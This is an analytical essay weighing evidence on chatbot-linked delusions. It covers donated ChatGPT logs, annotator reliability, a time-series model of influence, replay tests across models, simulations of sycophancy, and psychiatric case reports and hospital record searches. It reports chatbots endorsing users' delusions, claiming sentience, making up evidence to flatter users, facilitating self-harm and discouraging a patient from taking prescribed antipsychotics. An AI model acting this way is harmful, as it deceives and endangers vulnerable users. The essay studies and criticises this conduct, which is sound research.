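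The preprint reports messages of romantic interest in all 19 logs, but later, like the summary, reports that 15 of the 19 participants expressed such interest. Both can be true if the second figure counts only users with at least five such messages, of whom there were 15. The annotator's kappa for misrepresented abilities is .08 in the text but .25 in the appendix, and the counts in the appendix give .25. Among the codes that people found in the sample, the lowest kappa in the appendix is .03, for friendly but non-romantic attachment by the chatbot. The preprint and the summary both describe summarizing the user's words as the most common form of sycophancy, at 36.3%, but the appendix lists affirmation at 65%.

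Further errors appeared as the results spread. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that chatbots "often" encouraged or facilitated self-harm, though they did so in about seven of 69 cases. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described the material as 19 conversations, when it was 4,761 conversations from 19 people. Futurism repeated the 33.3% but added that Moore had called such exchanges "edge cases" among these users.

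### Is the file what the user saw?

Ten of the 19 donors sent the JSON file that ChatGPT produces, and one sent HTML. The JSON files include the time of each message and the name of the model that wrote each reply. The other eight donors sent PDF or Word files, which usually lack both. Anyone can edit any of these files, including the JSON, which is plain text. Inventing 100,000 coherent messages would be a lot of work, but a donor could delete an awkward exchange in seconds, and only a comparison with the company's own copy could rule that out.

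Weaknesses in the PDF and Word files matter because the published rates average across users. These files contain just 6% of the messages, but they come from eight of the 19 users, who carry 42% of the weight.

An unaltered export still needs interpretation. ChatGPT stores each conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for another answer. Moore and colleagues reduced each tree to a single thread by keeping the branch that was current at export, or the longest branch if none was marked as current. If a user rejected three sober answers about his theory and continued from a flattering fourth, the thread would show only the flattering answer, as if it had been the first. The raw JSON contains the rejected answers, so researchers could count how often this happened.

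They also left out messages that ChatGPT had hidden from the user, such as system instructions and tool output, which can influence its replies. ChatGPT's memory of other conversations can also influence its replies, and some of those conversations may be missing from the donated file.

*DelusionEval* roughly checks how much an excerpt leaves out. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and had GPT-4o, the model most of these users had talked to, generate new replies. Delusional content appeared in 86.2% of the original replies and 50.3% of the new ones. Romantic or friendly attachment fell from 67.0% to 36.0%.

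Much of this drop was predictable, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies showed the behaviour. A second attempt would score lower even under identical conditions, just as students chosen for their best exam result usually do worse in the next exam. The rest could come from missing memories, different system instructions or a different version of GPT-4o. About a quarter of the original replies also came from models that nobody could identify. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the gap doesn't measure how much memory mattered.

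A separate test varied only the amount of earlier conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, a newer model, GPT-5.4, failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies, and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. This is good evidence that earlier conversation can change a reply, and a reason to be careful with logs from donors who gave a single conversation or left out their early chats.

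Researchers do not know which model eight or nine of the 19 users had (the preprint's text and table differ). Even when the name is known, the model's behaviour may have changed over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that the behaviour of the same API endpoint, the address through which programs reach a model, had completely reversed when it was retested two months later. Models also differ greatly from each other: GPT-4o endorsed the user's delusion in 36.7% of its new replies to *DelusionEval* excerpts, which were chosen for this behaviour, and GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2%. Since 81% of the donated chats were with GPT-4o, the rates in them are a poor guide to later products.

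Despite these gaps, the logs are strong evidence that chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient. The annotator found at least five such messages in 18 of the 19 logs, and people almost always agreed with it on which messages qualified. The chatbots sent these messages whatever the missing chats contain. A missing chat could show that the user had asked for a story, which would change what the messages meant, but this is unlikely to explain all 18 logs.

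### Comparison with ordinary users

Moore and colleagues do not make the much bigger claim that these replies are typical of delusional spirals in particular. They write that several of their codes capture behaviour that also occurs in harmless conversations, and that nobody should use the codebook to sort delusional logs from other logs. To learn whether the replies are unusual, researchers still need each code's base rate among ordinary users.

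*DelusionEval* does not fill this gap, because it applies 16 of the codes to new replies within the same users' conversations. Other researchers can check some of the coding by requesting 725 anonymized excerpts for non-commercial work under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026). But the excerpts are a small, hand-picked sample of the same logs, so they can't supply a base rate either.

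Using the annotator to compare affected users' logs with ordinary users' logs could give badly wrong results for rare codes, as the violent messages show. The annotator flagged 133 messages as violent, but only 82 were, so the raw count was 62% too high. Users wrote about half of the messages in the dataset, or roughly 200,000. The 51 false alarms therefore amounted to only about one in 4,000 user messages, yet they made up 38% of the messages flagged.

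Now suppose that ordinary users send violent messages a tenth as often and that the annotator makes false alarms at the same rate.

| | Donated logs | Ordinary users (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Real violent messages flagged | 82 | 8 |
| False alarms | 51 | 51 |
| Total flagged | 133 | 59 |
| Share of flagged messages that are real | 62% | 14% |

The real difference is tenfold, but the annotator's counts differ by a factor of only 2.3. Ordinary users' chats contain less apocalyptic role-play, so they might set off fewer false alarms, which would make the distortion smaller. The calculation also ignores violent messages that the annotator missed. The manual review could not find these because it covered only flagged messages.

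To avoid this problem, people would have to read the flagged messages from both groups, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many were missed. Common codes with few false alarms, such as claims of sentience, would need less of this checking. The ordinary users should also have had long conversations with the same model versions. Otherwise, chat length or a software update, rather than delusions, might explain a difference in the percentages.

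## Can the logs show whether the chatbot or the user drove the delusion?

Individual logs contain examples of the user driving the delusion and of the chatbot driving it. In one case that Moore and colleagues summarize, the user drove much of it. The user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into one conversation after another, revising it each time. The chatbot came to claim that it had caused "emergent behavior". In another case, the user cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others were suppressing.

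A log can therefore show who defended a false belief. It is much harder to tell whether the defence made a difference, because the user might have kept believing without it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tried to answer this statistically, using the same 19 users' logs.

### Four pathways of influence

The analysis starts from the annotator's labels, which mark each message as endorsing a delusion or not. By this count, 27,677 of the users' 180,921 messages were delusional (15.3%), and so were 59,822 of the chatbots' 209,526 (28.6%). Mehta and colleagues then predicted each label from the labels before it. Their model has four pathways: chatbot to user, user to chatbot, and each speaker's influence on their own later messages. For a user's message, the equation is:

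ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here p is the probability that the message is delusional, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The baseline α differs from user to user. The term z₁ is a running total of the chatbot's recent delusional messages, z₂ is the same for the user's own, and β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly each total affects the next message. Both totals fade with every turn the user takes:

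new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + new delusional messages)

A larger λ means faster fading, and the half-life is ln(2) ÷ λ. Each total starts from zero in a new conversation. A matching pair of equations covers the chatbot's messages.

The April 2026 version of the study gives these estimates:

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns of the speaker affected | Average influence across the logs (log-odds) |
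|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.24 | 2.54 | 1.08 |

In the October revision, the chatbot's influence on the user has a strength of 1.25 and a decay rate of 0.86, both almost unchanged. Suppose an average user has a 4.8% baseline probability of writing a delusional message, and the chatbot sends one. Its influence fades once before the user replies, so it adds 1.25 × e^(−0.86), or about 0.53, to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 7.9%. One turn later, the probability falls to 5.9% if nothing else delusional has come up. If every chatbot reply were delusional, the chatbot's influence alone would raise the probability to about 11%.

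The user's influence on the chatbot is stronger at first. In the revised model, one delusional message from an average user raises the probability that the chatbot's next message is delusional from 7.1% to 21%. But this estimate is uncertain. In the April version, the 95% confidence interval for the pathway's strength included zero (−3.16 to 8.31), even though the text describes all four pathways as significant.

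The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Based on the April figures, a chatbot whose earlier replies had all been delusional would have about an 80% chance of producing another delusional reply, even if the user had written nothing delusional. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because users tend to start sharp rises in delusional content and the chatbot keeps them going.

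To test whether the chatbot influenced the user at all, they fitted a second model without that pathway and compared how well the two models fit the data. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood, was 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each parameter removed. By chance alone, it would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand times. But the statistic also grows with the amount of data, and the improvement is small when spread over 180,921 user messages. It is equivalent to raising the probability the model gives the correct label from 80% to 80.7%. The chatbot's messages almost certainly help predict the user's next message, but only a little.

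### Prediction and cause

This test follows the logic of Granger causality. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" a second if the past values of both predict the second better than its own past values alone. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the method detects predictive relations, which need not be causal. For example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so someone who measured only those two could conclude that one drives the other, even if neither does.

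A worsening manic episode could lead to more delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot, even if the chatbot's delusional replies don't influence the user. In an invented example, a man exchanges 1,000 messages with a chatbot in a calm week and another 1,000 in a manic week. In the manic week, he writes about grander things and the chatbot takes up his themes, so both produce more delusional messages. Within each week, though, a delusional reply has no effect on what he writes next.

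| | Calm week | Manic week | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional replies | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Followed by a delusional user message | 5 (5%) | 300 (50%) | 305 (44%) |
| Other replies | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Followed by a delusional user message | 45 (5%) | 200 (50%) | 245 (19%) |

Over both weeks, the man is more than twice as likely to write something delusional after a delusional reply. The difference remains after taking his own previous message into account. If the messages within each week are independent of each other, and his previous message was not delusional, his next message is delusional 39% of the time after a delusional reply and 14% of the time after any other. The reply helps to predict his next message because it is evidence of which week it is.

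A model with a long enough history of the user's messages could infer the week without using the chatbot's. But the user's influence on himself has a half-life of only about 2.4 turns, so the fitted model makes little use of anything he wrote more than ten turns earlier.

A shared topic could have the same effect within a single day. A conversation about cosmic codes will contain more delusional messages from both sides than one about dinner. The equations include a separate baseline for each user but not for each conversation, so the estimates of influence can partly reflect differences between topics. The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself could also be too high, because when a chatbot stays on a delusional topic, its earlier messages will seem to drive the later ones.

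The comparison with the smaller model can't settle this, because neither model includes mania, sleep or topic. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) notes Granger's own warning that leaving out relevant variables can produce spurious results. In the paper's simulations, a hidden common cause produced false links between two series that had no effect on each other. Running the series backwards, which catches some other kinds of false alarm, could not rule out a hidden common cause.

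Labelling errors can also create false links. Suppose a man writes something delusional, the annotator misses it, and the chatbot endorses it. His next message is delusional too, because his belief has not changed. The labels now show a non-delusional message, then a delusional reply, then a delusional message, which makes the chatbot appear to have started the delusion.

*Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding, 2007) shows that, in a simple linear model where one series drives another, errors in measuring the driver can create a false link in the opposite direction. In the paper's simulations, heavy noise completely reversed the apparent direction. Noise can also hide a real link. The model uses continuous measurements and random errors, so it is only an analogy for yes-or-no labels, but the concern is practical here because the annotator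 often mislabelled users' delusions.

Even perfect labels would describe only what people wrote. Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks while he still largely believed in his discovery, and an annotator would have no reason to label a question like "is this real?" as delusional. Another user might type a character's lines in a story without believing any of them. The model therefore measures how delusional writing spreads through a conversation, and the user's belief could rise or fall at different times from the writing.

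Nineteen users are also too few to estimate reliably how much the chatbot's influence varies from person to person. The April version put the standard deviation at 0.63, around an average of 1.27. If this spread is roughly right, some users were hardly influenced and others were influenced about twice as strongly as average. The model also treats each conversation as independent, although ChatGPT can remember earlier ones. It would therefore miss any influence that builds up across conversations over weeks, which may be the most important kind.

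Mehta and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that the order of events is better evidence than a plain correlation, and that an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. I think both points are right. A user's message on Tuesday cannot have caused the chatbot's reply on Monday. The hypothesis could also have failed the test, since finding that the chatbot's replies added nothing to the predictions would have counted against a strong and immediate influence on users. But a hidden cause can produce the same order of events, and the ethical objection does not apply to experiments on the chatbot's side of the conversation, where nobody can be harmed.

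### Replaying the conversations with other chatbots

*DelusionEval* is an experiment of that kind. It replays excerpts from the donated logs to other chatbots. Every chatbot received the same conversation history, including what the original chatbot had written. The 589 excerpts came from 18 users and yielded 677 test cases across 16 behaviours, because some excerpts tested more than one behaviour. The results for a selection of models available in spring 2026 are below.

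| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 48.9% | 8.5% | 20.6% |
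| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 11.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The researchers chose the excerpts because of the original replies, so the fair comparison is between the other models. Given the same messages, Grok 4.20 endorsed the delusion in 62.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. So the users' words did not make endorsement inevitable. A company that says its product just followed the user's lead would have to explain why another product rarely endorsed the delusion in response to the same messages.

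Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of its replies, so a low score on one measure can be misleading. When one user wrote that they had promised to make the chatbot feel things, the small GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the full GPT-5.4 went along with it.

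The figures on harm come from only six users for discouraging self-harm and four for facilitating violence. The results for delusional content are firmer. GPT-4o's average rate across the four behaviours in that category was 34.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6). Leaving out any one user did not reverse the difference.

Replay can also test part of the four-pathway model. Two of the pathways describe influences on the chatbot, so researchers could rewrite earlier messages and see whether the next reply changes. *DelusionEval* varied only the length of the history. GPT-5.4 gave weaker replies to suicidal users after a longer history, which is consistent with a chatbot's own earlier replies influencing it. But the added history also contained the user's messages, so either speaker's messages could have weakened the replies.

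Replay cannot test the pathways that end at the user. It shows how GPT-5.4 would have replied to a man's message about his discovery, but his next message stays the same whatever GPT-5.4 writes. In reality, he might have dropped the idea, argued with the chatbot or switched to a more agreeable one. Each new reply also comes in the middle of a conversation that another chatbot helped to create. If he had talked to GPT-5.4 from the beginning, the conversation might never have become delusional, or might have become so in a different way. The researchers say that designing an experiment with real or simulated users was too difficult.

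### What would happen to a perfectly rational user?

Nobody can rerun a conversation with the same user, so some researchers have simulated users instead. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts out 50% confident in a claim, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round, she states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, making it up if necessary.

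Each piece of evidence points to the truth 60% of the time, so it shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a run as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer. That requires odds of 99 to 1, which she reaches after receiving 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one, because 1.5¹² is about 130. If the chatbot is sycophantic, a few early reports for the false answer make her more likely to state it as her opinion, and the chatbot then gives her more support for it.

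The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users came to believe the false answer. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer. This suggests that much of the danger comes from feedback between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies.

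Two safeguards reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A chatbot restricted to true statements could still mislead the user by reporting them selectively. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic spiralled much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies.

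These results show that sycophancy could produce a delusional spiral even in a user who is not ill and reasons soundly. They cannot show that this happened to any of the 19 users, because the researchers assumed that the chatbot's replies change the user's mind, which is the point in dispute. The researchers also chose the simulation's settings arbitrarily, although they report that the overall pattern does not depend much on them. The simulated user cannot consult friends, books or a second chatbot, whereas Brooks could turn to Gemini.

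In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically, then tested it on people with a harmless puzzle. If a chatbot keeps supplying examples that fit a rational person's guess, and the person treats them as independent evidence, they become more certain without getting closer to the truth. In the puzzle, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three were even, but many people first guess in such puzzles that the numbers increase by two. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of GPT-5.1, which gave them further examples.

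Among those who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% did with the unmodified chatbot, similar to the 8.4% with a version instructed to confirm each person's guess. The unmodified chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic versions did.

This experiment is one of several trials that randomize how a chatbot behaves. Unlike the logs, it gives direct evidence that a chatbot's choice of replies can change what people conclude, because random assignment rules out mania or a shared topic as the explanation. But a wrong guess about three numbers is very different from a delusion. Participants had no reason to care about the rule, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, whereas a delusional spiral can last for weeks.

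## What do clinical case reports and hospital records add?

A psychiatrist who treats a chatbot user can supply much of what a log lacks, including a diagnosis, a history of drugs and sleep, and an account of what happened when the conversations stopped. Only a few published cases combine this information with a reading of the chats. Larger totals have been published, but they aren't counts of patients. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but its list includes conceptual articles, a survey of 1,004 students and the study of 19 users' logs.

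### Three patients and their chats

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, took an antidepressant and a stimulant, and had never been psychotic. She began using GPT-4o after losing a lot of sleep while on call. Along with more ordinary requests, she used it to try to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

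She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about him. It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed online traces of him, described "digital resurrection tools" and told her she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

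Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs, and she went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, resumed the antipsychotic, and left after three days without persistent delusions.

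*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He gave his doctors a transcript that began after the drug use and continued until he was in the emergency department. ChatGPT had advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it.

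The doctors detained him, and on the ward he accepted olanzapine and sleeping tablets. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks, but was mildly manic again when he entered a private clinic. He refused olanzapine again there and recovered over the following weeks without it. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

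Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard voices. Her parents had taken away her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had earlier symptoms of anxiety and depression, a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she had been drinking energy drinks. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks on olanzapine and, briefly, a sedative. About two months after first arriving at hospital, she had a depressive episode. Her diagnosis was bipolar disorder.

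That diagnosis offers an explanation that nobody could have found in the messages. Bipolar disorder can begin in adolescence without a chatbot, but lost sleep can set off a manic episode, and the girl recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot. If the chatbot contributed by keeping her awake, the hours may have mattered more than the replies, and a chatbot that contradicted her for just as long might have done as much harm.

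Ms. A had already lost sleep at work before she first opened ChatGPT, so that loss is a confounder. She then spent a second night awake with the chatbot, and the sleep she lost that night may be part of how the chatbot affected her.

### Stopping and starting again

When a patient falls ill after taking a new drug, doctors ask whether the illness began after the first dose and whether anything else could explain it. They also ask whether the patient improved after stopping the drug (dechallenge) and whether the illness returned when the patient took it again (rechallenge). A positive rechallenge is especially persuasive evidence that the drug caused the illness, because a coincidence is less likely to happen twice.

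The Naranjo scale scores the answers to ten such questions. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* applies it to a patient who became psychotic on a tuberculosis drug. The case scored 4, which means the drug was a "possible" cause. It lost a point because the doctors could not rule out the patient's other drugs as the cause. If they had ruled those drugs out, the case would have gained two points instead, for a total of 7, or "probable".

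The scale is meant for drugs, but a rough scoring of Ms. A's case shows where the method runs into trouble with chatbots.

| Question | What happened to Ms. A | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the illness follow the exposure? | Her psychosis followed long sessions with ChatGPT | +2 | +2 |
| Could something else explain it? | Lost sleep, a stimulant, a mood disorder | −1 | −1 |
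| Did she improve after stopping? | Yes, but on antipsychotics and without the stimulant | 0 | +1 |
| Did the illness return on re-exposure? | Yes, but after lost sleep and changes to three drugs | 0 | +2 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the illness? | Yes, doctors examined her in hospital | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **2 (possible)** | **5 (probable)** |

The other five questions, such as whether earlier reports were conclusive, score zero here. The result depends on dechallenge and rechallenge, and Ms. A's case does not cleanly test either. When she first recovered, her doctors had changed all her medication. By the time she relapsed, her psychiatrist had reversed those changes and she had lost sleep again. The length of her break from ChatGPT is also unclear, because Pierre and colleagues write in one place that she resumed using it and in another that she continued.

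Ms. A had also switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time she relapsed. She found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from it. Pierre and colleagues say this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was coincidental. The relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without a flattering chatbot, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o contributed to the first episode, because a belief that has formed once may return more easily.

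The points for timing are also less secure than they look. Ms. A was already short of sleep when she raised the idea that her brother had left something for her to find, and the chatbot then elaborated on it. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the log that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in her delusions. The log is good evidence that ChatGPT encouraged her, but she might have ended up in the hospital that morning anyway. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in her care, told Live Science for *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

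Later summaries omit some of these complications. Augustin and colleagues write that the case "demonstrates relapse upon re-engagement with chatbot after cessation of antipsychotics", and Abesadze and colleagues describe the relapse in much the same way. Neither account of the relapse includes the restarted stimulant or the lost sleep. A reader who saw only these summaries would think the rechallenge was far less confounded than it was.

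Clean tests of whether stopping chatbot use is enough to relieve psychosis will remain rare, because acute psychosis is an emergency and few doctors would withhold antipsychotics to find out. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a woman who believed that her husband was secretly writing her chatbot's messages. Her treatment combined antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot. She recovered over several weeks, but there is no way to tell which of these helped.

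A similar problem arises in Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*. A 19-year-old man was already psychotic when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, so the chatbot can't have started his illness, but it did encourage him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and over about three months his delusions weakened and he used the chatbot less. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that his stability closely tracked his acceptance of the injections.

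This case supports the narrower causal claim that a chatbot's advice led a patient to miss treatment and so prolonged his illness. That claim is easier to check because doctors can compare the date of the advice with the date of the missed dose. But people with psychosis often refuse medication because they don't think they are ill, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that this could have contributed. The man in Shah and Morrin's report refused olanzapine again weeks after his care plan had ruled out using ChatGPT, so he might have refused it the first time even without the chatbot's advice.

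Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also included deleting the chat history in the young man's safety plan. This may have been sensible treatment, but it removes the record needed to check the dates.

One Danish case has fewer competing causes. A student in his twenties developed grandiose delusions while using ChatGPT intensely over about eight weeks. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs, and generally slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch, although he was under strain from his thesis and illness in his family. He never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, so it can't explain his recovery. The case also can't show whether stopping ChatGPT would have helped, because he kept writing to it in hospital while the staff saw him improve. He later said he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to be discharged.

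The student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but the staff did not ask him about it further. His psychiatrist grasped how grandiose the delusions had been only after reading the full log months later, and then settled on a diagnosis of mania.

### Searching the records of whole hospitals

Two research groups have looked for such patients by searching hospital notes for words like "chatbot". This avoids one weakness of case reports, where doctors choose the most striking patients to write about. But the searches can still find only patients whose doctors mentioned a chatbot in their notes.

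In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, as Aarhus University reports in *New research*. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings in notes from September 2022 to June 2025, and found at least one of these in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors judged that the notes of 38 were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The assessors also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example for companionship or to learn about their illness.

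The 126 patients are about one in 430 of those screened. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), surveys suggest that between a quarter and a half of people use chatbots for their mental health. The numbers are not directly comparable, because those surveys covered the general public or existing chatbot users, and the Danish search began before ChatGPT existed. But if even one in 20 of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, the 126 found in the notes would be fewer than 5% of about 2,700 users.

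Dividing 38 by 126 also doesn't tell us that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them, because a doctor is more likely to write down that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion than that it helped him with a cover letter. The Danish researchers warn that their results give no incidence rate and no evidence of what would have happened without the chatbots.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search covered 215,712 patients and notes from December 2022 to April 2026. After keyword searches and manual screening, 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder remained. Two raters concluded that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions involving AI, but their notes didn't document any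 chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

The raters then assigned the first 28 patients to the roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis, using a typology by the psychiatrist John Torous and his co-authors. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes the typology.

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
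| Object | Becomes the focus of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful narrative with the user through dialogue | 0 |
| None of these | | 1 |

The absence of co-authors probably reflects the source material. A clinical note might record in one sentence that a patient had been talking to ChatGPT about spirits, but only the conversation itself shows how a story grew from one message to the next. Donated logs contain these conversations, and Bergson and colleagues call for future studies that include them.

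For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), this was a first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of patients with neutral AI use and 29% of those whose delusions merely featured AI. But a first psychotic episode does not mean a patient was previously well. Of the 28, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, which helps explain why the raters found so few catalysts.

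Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Doctors' habits could also have contributed to the difference. A psychiatrist who meets a newly psychotic patient takes a long history and asks what has changed in recent months, but might not ask a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years what he does on his phone. The psychiatrist might then learn that he uses ChatGPT only if he happens to mention it.

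Similar caution applies to the dates. Of the 28 cases, 24 appear in notes written after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period makes up more than half of the study, and chatbot use and publicity about chatbots were growing, so most cases would probably have fallen in it even if GPT-4o had been no worse than earlier models.

### What the 0.013% measures

Dividing 28 by 215,712 gives 0.013%, which Bergson and colleagues present as an estimate of prevalence. A case reaches the records only if the patient volunteers it or somebody asks, and the doctor then writes it down in words that the search can find:

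recorded share = true share × share disclosed × share written down

Hospital notes may undercount cases because patients may not disclose their chatbot use and doctors may not record it, an ascertainment bias that Bergson and colleagues list among their limitations. If one in five affected patients disclosed their use and doctors recorded half of those disclosures, the notes would include only a tenth of the cases, and the true share would be 0.13%. These proportions are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones at Vanderbilt. The notes may also overcount cases, since a note that ChatGPT made a patient worse may record only the impression of a doctor or a worried parent.

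The denominator is also unclear. Bergson and colleagues describe the 0.013% in their results as a share of patients receiving mental health care, which fits the denominator of 215,712, but in their discussion they call it conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. That would require dividing by the number of patients with that diagnosis, which they do not give. If one in 20 patients had that diagnosis, the share would be about 0.26%.

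They add that their estimate converges with OpenAI's figures, which show possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages. But OpenAI counts signs of illness in conversations, whatever caused them. A woman with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about her voices and gets excellent advice could count towards OpenAI's figure, but should not count as a case at Vanderbilt. OpenAI's figures also describe ChatGPT's users over a week, while the Vanderbilt estimate covers more than three years and describes psychiatric patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot.

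If the two figures measured the same thing, the hospital's should be much higher, because psychosis is more common among psychiatric patients than among the public, and these patients had over three years in which to become cases. Instead, it is lower than OpenAI's figure for users. It is closer to the share of messages, which does not measure how many people are affected.

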